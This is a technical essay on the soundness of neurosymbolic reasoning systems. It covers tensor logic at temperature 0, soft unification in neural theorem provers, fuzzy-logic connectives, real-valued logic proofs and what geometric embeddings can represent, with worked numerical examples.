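Earlier in the paper, Domingos defines the step function so that 0 goes to 0. If the sigmoid at temperature 0 follows the same convention, perpendicular vectors also pass, because their dot product of 0 stays 0. The limit then rises to 2D vectors, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis. But computers rarely get exactly 0 for the dot product of two perpendicular vectors with many non-zero entries. Rounding leaves something like 0.00000001, which the sigmoid turns into 1 if it is positive.

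Random vectors do no better with the sigmoid at temperature 0, although a threshold of ½ works well for them. About half of all pairs of random vectors have a positive dot product, regardless of the number of dimensions. For a set of 100 members in 10,000 dimensions, the sigmoid at temperature 0 accepts about half of all non-members, while a threshold of ½ accepts 3 in 10 million.

Where the program applies the sigmoid also matters. The entries of an embedded table such as abᵀ are coordinates rather than truth values, and rounding them can create errors even when the vectors are exactly perpendicular. Suppose Alice and Bob are the perpendicular unit vectors a = [0.6, 0.8] and b = [0.8, −0.6], and the table stores only the fact that Alice is a parent of Bob. If the program rounds each positive entry of abᵀ to 1 and every other entry to 0, "Alice is a parent of Alice" scores 0.84. The program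 has to extract the scores of named objects before rounding anything, as in the procedure that Domingos recommends for random vectors.

### A threshold of one half

Tensor logic allows a constant in an equation, so a programmer can subtract ½ from each score before applying the sigmoid. At temperature 0, this sets a threshold at ½. This repair handles all the weak similarities in the examples so far, as long as they occur one at a time.

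Suppose Ada is not French, and three people who are French each have a similarity of 0.3 to her, perhaps because they work in the same profession. If the program stores "is French" as a sum of vectors, Ada scores 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9, which passes the threshold, so the program concludes that she is French. This can happen even if the three French people don't resemble each other. Their vectors could be [1, 0, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 0], with Ada at roughly [0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.85].

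A higher threshold fails once there are enough French people similar to Ada. If a fourth French person also has a similarity of 0.3 to Ada and none to the other three, Ada's score rises to 1.2, while each person who really is French scores 1. Any threshold that admits the French people then admits Ada too.

The score of 1.2 also shows that these numbers are not probabilities, a point Rocha and colleagues stress. Tensor logic can calculate exact probabilities by multiplying and adding tables of given probabilities, but that calculation involves no temperature. Raising a rule's temperature softens its logic without giving the result a probabilistic meaning.

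### Rounding each similarity before adding

The remaining option is to apply the threshold to the individual similarities before the program adds them up. Each 0.3 then becomes 0, so Ada's score is 0 and the error is gone.

Adding up small similarities also lets a program generalize. Suppose that Ada is French, that her nationality is missing from the database, and that the three people are her cousins. The same three similarities of 0.3 are now good evidence, and a program that adds them up will guess her nationality correctly, while a program that rounds them to 0 will make no guess. A program cannot determine from the vectors which of the two situations it is in.

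Similarities above the threshold cause the opposite problem. Bob and Charlie's similarity of 0.6 rounds up to 1, so the program treats them as the same person and applies every fact in the database about Bob to Charlie with full weight. Rounding is safe only if the similarity between every two different objects is below the threshold. The rounded Gram matrix is then the identity, and the program does the same calculation as it would with one-hot vectors.

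Rounding early also means the program can't store a set of facts as a single summed vector. A score of 0.9 against the sum could come from three similarities of 0.3 or from one of 0.9, and the score alone doesn't show which. The program has to store the facts separately and compare the query with each one.

The vectors can have far fewer dimensions than there are objects. For a million objects with random vectors in 300 dimensions, the chance that any pair has a dot product above ½ is less than one in a million. But a program that uses vectors this way only checks whether two of them stand for the same object, so they serve as names.

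A different function would behave as Domingos describes. For vectors of length 1, e^((x − 1)/T) is 1 when an object is compared with itself, and as T falls to 0 it approaches 0 for any two different vectors, however similar. Raising T gives less similar objects more weight. A similarity of 0.3 has a weight of about 0.001 at T = 0.1 and about 0.5 at T = 1. With this function, a program at T = 0 is sound and makes no use of similarity. At any higher temperature, enough weak similarities can add up to a false conclusion. For example, at T = 0.1, 10,000 French people with a similarity of 0.3 to Ada would give her a score of about 9.

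Giving each rule its own temperature does not prevent unsound conclusions. If a rule at a higher temperature produces the guess that Bob is Charlie's parent, a grandparent rule at temperature 0 will use that guess like any other fact. The grandparent rule's conclusions still follow from its premises, but the program's conclusions may not follow from the database.

### The conditions that Rocha and colleagues set

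Rocha and colleagues judge tensor logic at temperature 0 more favourably, as part of a wider argument about when models work on inputs unlike their training data. Their criterion is that the structure a system uses to answer must match the process that generated the data, even if the system found that structure by approximate means. An approximation that training has tuned to one region of inputs fails the criterion, however accurate it is there. They say the criterion is not a theorem, but offer it as a better predictor of success and failure than a model's size, architecture or amount of data.

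Tensor logic at temperature 0 is sound if its embeddings are perpendicular and of length 1 and its rules are Datalog rules. Rocha and colleagues observe that such embeddings can be rotated into one-hot vectors without changing the result of any calculation based on dot products. Datalog excludes functions, which can keep generating new objects that a table of fixed size has no rows for.

The third condition is that the set of objects stays fixed. If a program has learned vectors for Alice, Bob and Charlie, and a new family of David, Eve and Frank is added, it has no vectors for them, although the grandparent rule also applies to them. Each new object needs a vector perpendicular to all the existing ones, which requires an extra dimension once all D dimensions are in use. The tables also grow. A relation with three arguments over 1,000 objects has a billion cells, and one more object adds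 about three million. The software that prepares calculations for graphics processors compiles a program for tables of a given size and reuses it, so it has to compile the program again when the tables grow.

Rocha and colleagues suggest that the system either keep new objects in an external memory or extract the rule and pass it to an ordinary logic engine, as differentiable inductive logic programming does. The objection concerns the resources required and the learned vectors more than the rule itself. The equation for the grandparent rule is the same for three people or three million, and a programmer with the full Parent table can rerun it at any size.

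### Which components a conclusion depends on

Nearly every modern AI system contains a component fitted to data, and Rocha and colleagues give a rule for deciding when this matters. A computed quantity is limited by every fitted component on its inference path, the chain of calculations that leads to it, but not by fitted components elsewhere in the system. One of their examples is the Hamiltonian neural network, which learns a formula for the energy of a physical system and derives the motion from it. The designer builds in the equations that conserve energy, so the predicted motion conserves the learned energy exactly, but the trajectory is only approximate because it depends on the learned formula.

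This rule leads to a stricter judgment of tensor logic than the one Rocha and colleagues reach. Every conclusion in embedding space depends on the objects' trained vectors, so it is subject to their limits unless the vectors happen to be exactly perpendicular.

Rocha and colleagues accept Domingos's statement that temperature 0 turns the Gram matrix into the identity, and infer from it that the embeddings are perpendicular. But the sigmoid does not change the embeddings, so whether they are perpendicular depends on training alone. Later, they write that the exactness of tensor logic relies on the learned embeddings being "near-orthogonal", and they treat any shortfall as an error in learning that leaves the execution exact. But near-perpendicular embeddings are not enough to make the execution exact. If 10,000 French people each have a similarity of 0.0001 to Ada, their embeddings are all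 nearly perpendicular to hers, but the similarities still add up to a score of 1 for Ada.

### Errors over several stages

Rocha and colleagues also bound how far errors can grow when a system applies one fitted step after another. Let εₖ be the largest error that stage k adds by itself, and Lₖ the largest factor by which it can magnify an error in its input. The error after stage k is then at most εₖ plus Lₖ times the error after the previous stage. Applying this from the first stage to the last gives

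error after n stages ≤ ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ

If every stage is exact, all the ε's are 0, so the total is 0 whatever the L's are. If the stages magnify errors, the bound grows geometrically. Rocha and colleagues give the example of an error of 0.0001, which nobody would notice after one step but can matter after twenty.

Suppose a program traces ancestors in a family register by repeatedly multiplying a table by the Parent table, and each multiplication adds an error of up to 0.0001 to every entry. Each new entry is a sum over a person's two parents, so it can combine two old errors. This can double the existing error at each step, so L is 2. After n multiplications, the error is at most 0.0001 × (2ⁿ − 1). This bound is 0.0015 after four multiplications and 0.41 after twelve, and it passes a threshold of ½ at the thirteenth, when it reaches 0.82. This is the worst case, and errors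 that partly cancel will grow more slowly.

The bound does not support using a low temperature. The steepest slope of Domingos's sigmoid is 1/(4T), so the sigmoid can magnify an error 2.5 times at T = 0.1 and 25 times at T = 0.01. At T = 0 it jumps from 0 to 1, and no finite L exists. A threshold instead protects a chain of rules by erasing errors too small to cross it, as it does when a program re-embeds its results.

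### How the journal received tensor logic

The journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence had rejected Domingos's paper by November 2026. Pasquale Minervini was the handling editor. The journal's policy is to publish all reviews once it reaches a decision, and its page for the paper has one anonymous review and no reply from Domingos. Its list of decisions in early December 2026 shows no resubmission.

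The reviewer for Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence rated the paper "Bad" overall, said it contained nothing new to specialists, and accused Domingos of knowingly ignoring earlier work. In support, the reviewer attached an AI-generated list of 25 earlier systems and lines of research.

The first entry is TensorLog, which Cohen introduced in 2016. It turns Datalog rules into operations that a program can train by gradient descent, with each relation as a table of mostly zeros and each inference as a matrix multiplication. Domingos builds tensor logic on the same correspondence, but the text of his paper does not discuss TensorLog. TensorLog anticipates the exact part of his proposal, which works on tables of facts. The closer precedent for reasoning with learned vectors is another entry, the Neural Theorem Provers of Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), which search backwards from a question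 to supporting facts and let similar symbols match.

Almost all of the review is about novelty, and the reviewer does not examine the claim about temperature 0. In one entry that does bear on soundness, the reviewer notes that tensor logic uses recursive equations over real numbers without defining what they mean, a question that earlier work on an extension of Datalog had addressed.

The gap matters as soon as vectors overlap. Suppose Bob has two children, each with a similarity of 0.6 to him. Nobody in the database has grandchildren, so in Datalog the Ancestor table is complete after one round. In embedding space, without a threshold, multiplying the Parent table by itself gives the same table scaled by 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and each further round scales it by 1.2 again. The scores grow without limit, and forward chaining never stops. If the similarities were 0.4, each round would add 0.8 times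 what the previous round added, and the total would converge to five times the original table, a finite result that has no meaning in Datalog.

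## Soft matching and degrees of truth

A threshold would stop these scores from growing, because everything above it becomes 1, but it would also stop training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each number in the direction that reduces the program's error. Suppose a false statement scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, so the program outputs 1. Lowering the score to 0.59 leaves the output, and therefore the error, unchanged. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps, so gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the score.

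Designers get around this with a relaxation, which allows values between true and false. Some relax the test for whether two symbols are the same, and others relax the meaning of "and", "or" and "all".

### How the Neural Theorem Prover scores a proof

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, relaxed the matching of symbols. Their Neural Theorem Prover uses backward chaining, the method of the programming language Prolog. Forward chaining starts from the facts, but backward chaining starts from a question. It looks for facts that match the question and for rules whose conclusion matches it, and then turns the conditions of each matching rule into new questions. In Prolog, two names match only if they are identical. The Neural Theorem Prover gives every person and every relation a vector, and scores a match as

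match(u, v) = e^(−distance between u and v)

This is 1 if the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Variables still work exactly as they do in Prolog.

Suppose the database holds the facts Parent(Alice, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Charlie), along with the grandparent rule, and the question is Granny(Alice, Charlie). "Granny" does not appear in any fact or rule.

1. The prover compares the question with the rule's conclusion, Grandparent(x, z). If the vectors for "Granny" and "Grandparent" are 0.22 apart, they match at 0.8. The variable x becomes Alice and z becomes Charlie.
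2. The rule's conditions become the questions Parent(Alice, y) and Parent(y, Charlie). The two facts answer them exactly, with y as Bob, so every match here scores 1.
3. The proof's score is its worst match, 0.8.
4. The prover also tries every other proof. It can compare the question directly with Parent(Alice, Bob), for example, which requires Charlie to match Bob. With the vectors from the first section, [0, 0.6, 0.8] and [0, 1, 0], that match is 0.41, so this proof scores 0.41 at most.
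5. The question's score is that of its best proof, 0.8.

Scoring a conclusion by its best proof instead of a sum over proofs prevents weak matches from adding up, as they can in tensor logic. If 10,000 French people each match Ada at 0.3, "Ada is French" still scores only 0.3. But each proof is scored by its worst match, so doubts within a proof never accumulate. A proof that relies on twenty matches at 0.9 scores the same as a proof that relies on one such match.

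As long as no two names have the same vector, a proof that scores exactly 1 is an ordinary Prolog proof, because every match in it must be exact. A score below 1 doesn't guarantee this. At a threshold of 0.5, any two names less than 0.69 apart are interchangeable in every proof. The prover is also incomplete, because it limits proof depth and doesn't apply the same rule twice in one proof. With the two ancestor rules from the first section, it can find Charlie's grandparents but not his great-grandparents.

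### Distance has no direction

Suppose Eve is Frank's mother and David is his father, and the database records only Mother(Eve, Frank) and Parent(David, Frank). If "mother" and "parent" match at 0.8, the prover gives "Eve is a parent of Frank" a score of 0.8, which is reasonable, since every mother is a parent. It also gives 0.8 to "David is the mother of Frank", which is false. Because the distance between "mother" and "parent" is the same in both directions, no threshold can accept the valid inference and reject the invalid one.

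A rule applies in only one direction. If the database contains Parent(x, y) ← Mother(x, y), the valid inference from Mother to Parent scores 1 without relying on similarity, so training can move the two relations' vectors apart. The prover can also learn such rules. The programmer supplies a template whose relations are unknown vectors, and training moves those vectors towards the vectors of real relations. The training data consist of known facts, with a target of 1, and corrupted facts with some names swapped, with a target of 0.

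The prover often fails to learn the correct rule. In *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, de Jong and Sha (2019) generated artificial databases with a known rule built in and gave the prover three copies of the correct template. At least one copy became the right rule in about half of the runs for rules with one condition, and in 2% to 4% of runs for rules with two. When tested on facts that the rule would have predicted, the prover still ranked true facts above corrupted ones 81% to 89% of the time.

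They trace the failure to the way the prover assigns credit. If the rule to learn is that anyone who has a brother has a sibling, and Emily has a brother, the prover can prove that she has a sibling either by using the rule or by matching "has a sibling" directly with "has a brother". Each training step adjusts only the worst match in the best proof. If direct matching happens to start out ahead, it improves with every step and the prover never learns the rule. The prover then gets Emily right, but it will also conclude that someone whose only sibling is a sister has a brother. So a prover can be accurate on facts even though it has learned a symmetrical similarity in place of a one-way rule.

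Updating the two best proofs of each general type at every step raised the success rate for two-condition rules to 92%. For three-condition rules, updating the three best proofs of each type raised the rate from 2% to 64%.

A rule that the prover learns well may still be false. On a database of countries, Rocktäschel and Riedel's prover learned, with a confidence of 0.63, that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour. That is a useful guess, but it fails for Egypt and Israel, which border each other and lie in different regions.

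### What Maene and De Raedt require of a match

Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, list four properties that soft matching should have:

- Logically equivalent programs give every question the same score.
- Matching two symbols by way of a third never scores higher than matching them directly.
- A symbol can lie between two others, as grey lies between white and black.
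- Every proof of a fact can receive a gradient during training.

The Neural Theorem Prover has only the property about intermediate symbols. It can give different answers for two programs that imply the same facts about equality. Suppose white and grey match at 0.5, grey and black at 0.5, and white and black at 0.25. One program lists white, grey and black as colours and has a rule that every colour equals itself. Another lists the facts "white equals white", "grey equals grey" and "black equals black". For the query "white equals black", the first program gives 0.25. The second gives 0.5, because the query can match "grey equals grey" through two matches at 0.5, and the score is that of the weakest match.

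The problem comes from scoring a chain of matches by its minimum. The detour through grey then scores higher than the direct match unless white and black match at 0.5 or more, in which case grey would no longer lie between them. If the match scores are multiplied instead, the detour scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, no better than the direct match. Maene and De Raedt prove that, with multiplication and a symmetric match score, no detour scores higher than the direct match if and only if the match score has the form e^(−d) for some distance d.

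Their system, DeepSoftLog, treats each soft match as an independent random event and calculates the probability that at least one proof holds. In their example, an alarm goes off if there is an earthquake (probability 0.2) or a landslide (0.1), and Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it (0.5). Both proofs that Mary calls depend on her hearing the alarm. The exact method counts that event once, which gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14. Treating the proofs as independent would give 0.145, and taking the minimum and maximum, as the Neural Theorem Prover does, would give 0.2.

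On the task of inferring a country's region from its neighbours' regions, DeepSoftLog scored 97.7 out of 100, against 87.4 for the original prover. With the minimum put back in, it scored 23.7. However, exact probability calculations quickly become intractable as programs grow. Keeping only the few best proofs takes less computation but brings back the training problem.

The repair does not solve the mother and parent problem, because Maene and De Raedt assume that similarity is symmetric. But DeepSoftLog lets the programmer decide which names have embeddings. If "mother" and "parent" have none, they never match each other, and an ordinary rule can connect them in one direction.

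Distance suits symmetrical relations, and *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes using it for one such relation, whether two whole statements match under Prolog's exact test. Training places statements near each other if they match and far apart if they don't. The fit is imperfect because exact matching is not transitive. Parent(Alice, Bob) and Parent(Charlie, Bob) both match Parent(x, Bob) but don't match each other, yet the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances to Parent(x, Bob). Using such distances only to decide what to try first doesn't make a prover less sound, since it still runs the exact test.

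### Degrees of truth

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the logical words as well as the relations. It represents each object as a vector or a larger table of numbers. A relation such as "is a friend of" is usually a neural network that takes in objects and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic supplies formulas for applying "and", "or" and "not" to these degrees. Training adjusts the vectors and networks to make all the statements in a knowledge base as true as possible together. *sLTN* (2026), an extension to structured data, describes this training as a search for maximum satisfiability.

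Fuzzy logic has several versions of "and". The product version multiplies the degrees. The Łukasiewicz version, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds them and subtracts 1, with a floor at 0. The minimum version, also known as Gödel's, takes the smaller degree. All three agree with ordinary logic when every degree is 0 or 1. In between, they diverge quickly:

| Premises, each true to degree 0.9 | Product | Łukasiewicz | Minimum |
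|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.90 |

If a rule has ten conditions, each true to degree 0.9, the rule's conditions are jointly satisfied to degree 0.9 under the minimum and 0 under Łukasiewicz. If the degrees are probabilities, each condition fails in 10% of cases, and the correct formula depends on how those failures overlap. The product is correct if the failures are independent, and the minimum is correct if they all happen in the same cases. Łukasiewicz is correct if no two conditions ever fail together, because the ten sets of failures then cover every case.

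Designers often choose among the product, the minimum and Łukasiewicz based on how well they train. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains that gradients under the product vanish when a premise is close to 0, and that the minimum passes a gradient only to the weakest premise. Łukasiewicz gives a gradient only if the degrees add up to more than the number of premises minus 1, so ten premises must average above 0.9. Badreddine and colleagues use the product but shift each degree slightly away from 0 to keep the gradient from vanishing. "False and true" then comes out slightly above 0, so the result no longer matches ordinary logic exactly, even when every premise is fully true or fully false.

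The treatment of "all" departs much further. Training needs every example to contribute, so Badreddine and colleagues replace "all" with a kind of average:

degree of "all" = 1 − √(average of (1 − degree)²)

If 399 swans are white and one is black, "all swans are white" is true to degree 1 − √(1/400) = 0.95. Users can replace the square with a higher power, which makes the average stricter, but with any finite power the degree of truth will still be close to 1 despite an exception if there are enough swans.

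*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) calls it "relatively naive" to treat fuzzy logic as a mere smoothing of ordinary logic, since many ordinary laws fail in it. Under the product, for example, if A is true to degree 0.5, then "A or not A" is true only to degree 0.75. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) points out that probability theory, unlike fuzzy logic, has one standard set of rules, but takes more computation because the number of possible worlds grows very rapidly.

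### One trained model is not a proof

A conclusion follows from a knowledge base only if it holds in every situation where the knowledge base holds. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) observes that many fuzzy systems compute a sentence's value in a single situation, such as the one that training happened to reach. Badreddine and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a knowledge base that contains only "A or B". A doesn't follow from it, since B alone could be true. But if A and B both start at 0, gradient descent raises them together until both are 1. A ended up true in all ten runs, so a program that checks only the trained result will wrongly conclude that A follows.

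The proposed remedy is to search for a counterexample by making A as false as possible while keeping the knowledge base true to at least 0.95. This search ended with A at 0 and B at 1, which correctly refutes the inference to A. A counterexample proves that a conclusion doesn't follow, but a failed search doesn't prove that it does, because gradient descent can miss a counterexample that exists. The program would then accept an invalid conclusion.

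The definition of "follows" also has an odd consequence when the threshold is below 1. Badreddine and colleagues usually combine the statements of a knowledge base with the same kind of average that they use for "all". Suppose a knowledge base contains two statements, A with degree 0.93 and B with degree 0.99. The knowledge base is true to degree 0.95, so it meets a threshold of 0.95 but A does not, and by this definition A does not follow from a knowledge base that contains it.

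### Soundness for the graded logic itself

A defender of fuzzy logic can reply that none of this counts against degrees of truth as such. A logic of degrees can have its own notion of what follows from premises, just as ordinary logic does, as long as someone defines it precisely and proves that the rules respect it. *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (Fagin, Riegel and Gray, 2020) gives such a definition and proof.

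In one system for reasoning with degrees of truth, a model gives each basic statement a value between 0 and 1, and the chosen logic determines the values of all compound statements. A sentence lists some statements and the combinations of values they may take. For example, a sentence could require the pair of values for A and B to lie in a set S. A sentence follows from others if every model that satisfies the others also satisfies it.

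Tracking a separate range of truth values for each statement loses information that tracking whole combinations of values keeps. For example, suppose "or" takes the larger value and "A or B" has the value 0.5. Then A and B each lie between 0 and 0.5, but those ranges also allow both to be 0.3, which would make "A or B" 0.3.

The system has one axiom, that every value lies between 0 and 1, and six rules. Five of the rules handle routine steps, such as reordering formulas or intersecting two sets of combinations. Only the sixth uses the logic's formulas for "and", "or" and "not", and it removes every combination they make impossible. Fagin and colleagues prove that these rules derive exactly the sentences that follow, so the system is sound and complete. Earlier complete systems had covered only formulas with the value 1. Badia, Fagin and Noguera (2022), in *New foundations of reasoning via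 real-valued first-order logics*, extended the result to logics with "all" and "some".

Derivations can be hard to find even when the system is complete. For the Łukasiewicz and minimum versions, Fagin and colleagues also give a decision procedure that splits the problem into cases and solves each by linear programming. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and they prove that the general problem is co-NP-hard, so a method that is always fast is unlikely to exist.

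The theorem holds for whichever logic the user picks, which limits what it implies about ordinary truth. For example, if ten premises each have the value 0.9, the system proves that their conjunction has the value 0.35 in product logic, 0 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.9 in minimum logic. All three proofs are sound, because soundness guarantees that the value is right in the chosen logic but doesn't determine which logic fits the premises.

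When the values are 0 and 1, the formulas for truth values give the same results as ordinary logic, so every ordinary assignment of true and false is also a model of the graded logic. The theorem therefore implies that if a proof in the graded logic shows that a conclusion has the value 1 whenever its premises do, the inference is also valid in ordinary logic. The reverse fails, since "A or not A" is a law of ordinary logic but cannot be proved in product logic. If a premise has the value 0.9, the theorem guarantees only the conclusion's degree of truth, not that the conclusion is true or that it is true 90% of the time.

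### Bounds instead of single values

Logical Neural Networks get closer to a statement about ordinary truth by giving each formula a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. In *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020), every neuron stands for a basic statement or for a logical word in a particular formula. A formula has the bounds 0 and 1 when nothing is known about it, and a lower bound above the upper one signals a contradiction. The network passes bounds up from statements to formulas and back down, and the process settles because bounds only ever tighten. In the Łukasiewicz version, if "A" and "if A then B" are each true to at least 0.9, B is true to at least 0.8.

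Riegel and colleagues prove that, with suitable formulas, the network's bounds enclose every probability that the starting information allows, provided that the information is consistent. If ten premises each have a probability of 0.9, their conjunction gets the bounds 0 and 0.9. This range contains the answers of all three fuzzy logics and is correct however the premises depend on each other, but it is too wide to be much use. The network's ranges can also be wider than necessary. If nothing is known about A, the network gives "A or not A" the bounds 0 and 1, although the probability of that statement is 1.

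When the premises are exactly 0 or 1 and the weights are suitably constrained, the network behaves like ordinary logic. On a test database of 102,707 facts about a university, it found all the right answers to 14 queries and no wrong ones. Riegel and colleagues also took a set of 937 problems from a standard library for theorem provers and removed those with functions or equality. The network proved all 25 that remained. But these networks have no embeddings for names, so they generalize between similar people no better than one-hot vectors do.

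More recent work extends the bounds to modal logic, which deals with what is necessary or possible across many situations. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the upward and downward passes, although none of its experiments needs the downward one. *Continuous Modal Logical Neural Networks* (2026) proves that its lower bounds are sound, but it has to estimate them from random samples of situations. The chance of an error of a given size shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. But the number of samples required can grow exponentially as the temperature falls and the soft minimum approaches a true minimum, unless the range of values shrinks too.

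The soundness proof in *Continuous Modal Logical Neural Networks* assumes that the lower bound for each basic statement is no higher than that statement's real probability. A similarity score from a trained embedding isn't guaranteed to meet this condition. *NSFL* (2026), a paper on applying logical operators to embeddings, notes that training usually teaches retrieval models to rank items against each other, so a score of 0.9 means only that an item ranks above those with lower scores. If a program uses that 0.9 as a lower bound on the probability that Bob is Charlie's parent, the bounds it derives may exclude the true probabilities.

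## Proofs about which rules geometric regions can represent

Containment between regions can express a one-way rule such as "every mother is a parent", which a score based on distance cannot. The region for "mother" can lie inside a larger region for "parent", but the larger region cannot lie inside the smaller one. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding* (Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, 2018) builds a theory of embeddings on this fact. Researchers can use the theory to prove which sets of rules a given kind of embedding can represent, and whether representing them also imposes other rules.

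### Relations as regions

A region-based embedding assigns each entity a vector and represents a pair of entities by concatenating their vectors. A relation is a region in the space of these concatenated vectors, and a fact holds if the vector for its pair lies inside the region. Most embedding models fit this description once they have a score threshold, since the pairs that pass it form a region.

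In the simplest example, each person is represented by a single number, so a pair of people is a point in the plane. Suppose "x is the mother of y" holds if y − x is between 1 and 2, and "x is a parent of y" holds if y − x is between 0 and 3. Both regions are diagonal bands, with the mother band inside the parent band. Every mother is therefore a parent, but a pair with a difference of 2.5 satisfies only the parent relation.

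Other rules translate similarly. If R and S together imply T, the overlap of their regions must lie inside T's region. If R and S exclude each other, their regions must not overlap. For the grandparent rule, the grandparent region must contain every pair (x, z) for which some point y makes both (x, y) and (y, z) parent pairs. An embedding captures a rule if the rule's condition holds for every possible vector, including vectors that no entity has yet.

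The facts that such an embedding accepts are closed under the captured rules, so forward chaining over them would add nothing. For example, if it accepts that Alice is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Charlie, the point for Alice and Charlie must lie in the grandparent region, because the rule holds for all vectors. The accepted facts are also consistent, since no pair can lie in two regions that don't overlap. There are no inference steps, so noise can't build up over a long chain the way it does when a program multiplies tables of random vectors. The guarantee also covers entities added later, whatever vectors they get.

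The accepted facts need not be in the deductive closure of the database. The embedding may accept that Eve is a parent of Charlie although nothing in the database implies it, and it will then also accept whatever the rules derive from that fact. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert present this as an advantage, because the embedding can predict missing facts while its predictions obey the rules.

### Translations and the maternal uncle

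TransE, published in 2013, represents a relation as a translation. The fact that e has relation r to f scores well if the vector e + r is near f. Chain rules can then be expressed as vector addition. For example, if the vectors for "has mother" and "has brother" add up to the vector for "has maternal uncle", then adding the first two to a person's vector gives the same point as adding the third.

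An embedding that combines relations by adding their vectors gets the same total in either order. If it captures the rule that "has mother" followed by "has brother" gives "has maternal uncle", it therefore also captures the reversed rule, in which "has brother" comes first. For example, if Tom has a brother, Ben, whose mother is Ann, the model wrongly concludes that Ann is Tom's maternal uncle.

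Changing the thresholds does not let a translation model distinguish the order of two relations. Whether the model accepts a pair depends only on the difference between the two vectors. The differences possible after two steps are the sums of one difference from each relation, and those sums are the same in either order. *RulE* (2022) points out that rotations in a plane, which other models use in place of translations, have the same flaw. It addresses this with a separate vector for each position in a rule's condition.

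Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert give a second example, which involves no chain. It uses three statements about traditional marriages: whoever a wife is married to is a husband, every wife has a husband who is married to her, and nobody is both a husband and a wife. Suppose the categories "husband" and "wife" are convex regions, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it, and that "is married to" is a translation model. Let w be any wife and h the husband who is married to her, so that w = h + r for some displacement r that the marriage relation allows. The model then also counts w as married to the point w + r, so w + r is a husband. Since w lies exactly halfway between h and w + r, which are both husbands, convexity makes w a husband too. This contradicts the third statement, so the model can satisfy all three only if there are no wives.

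### Why multiplicative scores cannot represent hierarchies

Another family of models scores facts by multiplication. Each relation is a matrix M, and the score for entities e and f is eᵀMf. DistMult, from 2015, uses only the diagonal of the matrix, which makes every relation symmetric, so "Alice is a parent of Bob" gets the same score as "Bob is a parent of Alice". The later model ComplEx avoids this by using complex numbers, and with enough dimensions it can separate any list of true facts from any list of false ones.

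ComplEx can therefore store facts adequately, but Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that neither it nor any other model of this family can represent ordinary hierarchies of relations. If R implies S, the matrix for R must be a multiple of the matrix for S. With the first entity fixed, the second entities that pass the threshold fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. R's half-space must fit inside S's, which is possible only if their boundaries are parallel. This must hold for every choice of first entity, and likewise for every choice of second entity, so the two matrices must be proportional.

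Suppose "lives in", "works in" and "was born in" each imply "has ties to". All four matrices are then multiples of one another. Rescaling a matrix can turn its threshold into either 1 or −1, so at least two of the three specific relations have the same threshold. Because their matrices are also proportional, one relation's region lies inside the other's. The embedding might therefore also capture the rule that everyone who works in a city was born there. SimplE, another model in the family, can capture a chain rule only trivially, when the premises never hold together or the conclusion holds for every pair.

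One can object that these proofs demand too much, since a database contains finitely many entities and an embedding could satisfy the rule for all of them without capturing it. ComplEx can do this, but the rule may then fail for a new entity, and training has nothing to generalize from. Restricting the vectors is another way to avoid the limits these proofs establish. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert mention a 2016 method in which the vectors for entity pairs have no negative entries. R then implies S whenever no entry of R's vector exceeds the matching entry of S's vector. The method does not extend easily to other kinds of rules.

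### What arbitrary convex regions can represent

The main positive theorem of Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert covers models that represent relations as convex regions of any shape. It applies to quasi-chained rules, in which each premise shares at most one variable with all the premises before it. The rule "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" qualifies, because its premises share only y. The rule "if x employs y and x is married to y, then x has a conflict of interest over y" does not, because its premises share x and y. Quasi-chained rules can also require something to exist, as in "every wife has a husband", which Datalog cannot express.

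Under the theorem, any finite set of facts that satisfies a set of quasi-chained rules has a convex embedding that captures the rules and, among the entities in those facts, accepts exactly those facts. For Datalog rules, the set can be the deductive closure of the database. The embedding then accepts exactly the facts that follow, so it is sound and complete for the known entities.

The proof builds the embedding from one-hot vectors:

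1. Each entity gets a one-hot vector, and each fact becomes a point with two 1s, one for each entity.
2. The region for a relation is the convex hull of its facts, the smallest convex region that contains all their points. It consists of all the weighted averages of those points.
3. The hull adds no facts about known entities. An average of entries that are 0 or 1 can equal 1 only if all of them are 1, so a pair of one-hot vectors is never an average of other pairs.
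4. The rules hold for all other vectors as well. Suppose x, y and z are averages of known people, with (x, y) and (y, z) both in the Parent region. Because y is an average of one-hot vectors, its weights show exactly how much of each known person it contains. The parent facts behind (x, y) and those behind (y, z) can therefore be joined at their middle people into complete chains. Each chain ends in a known grandparent fact, and (x, z) is an average of those facts.

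This embedding can generalize a little to new entities, but a new entity gets only the properties that its neighbours have in common. For example, an entity whose vector lies halfway between Bob's and Charlie's counts as a child of Alice only if both Bob and Charlie are her children.

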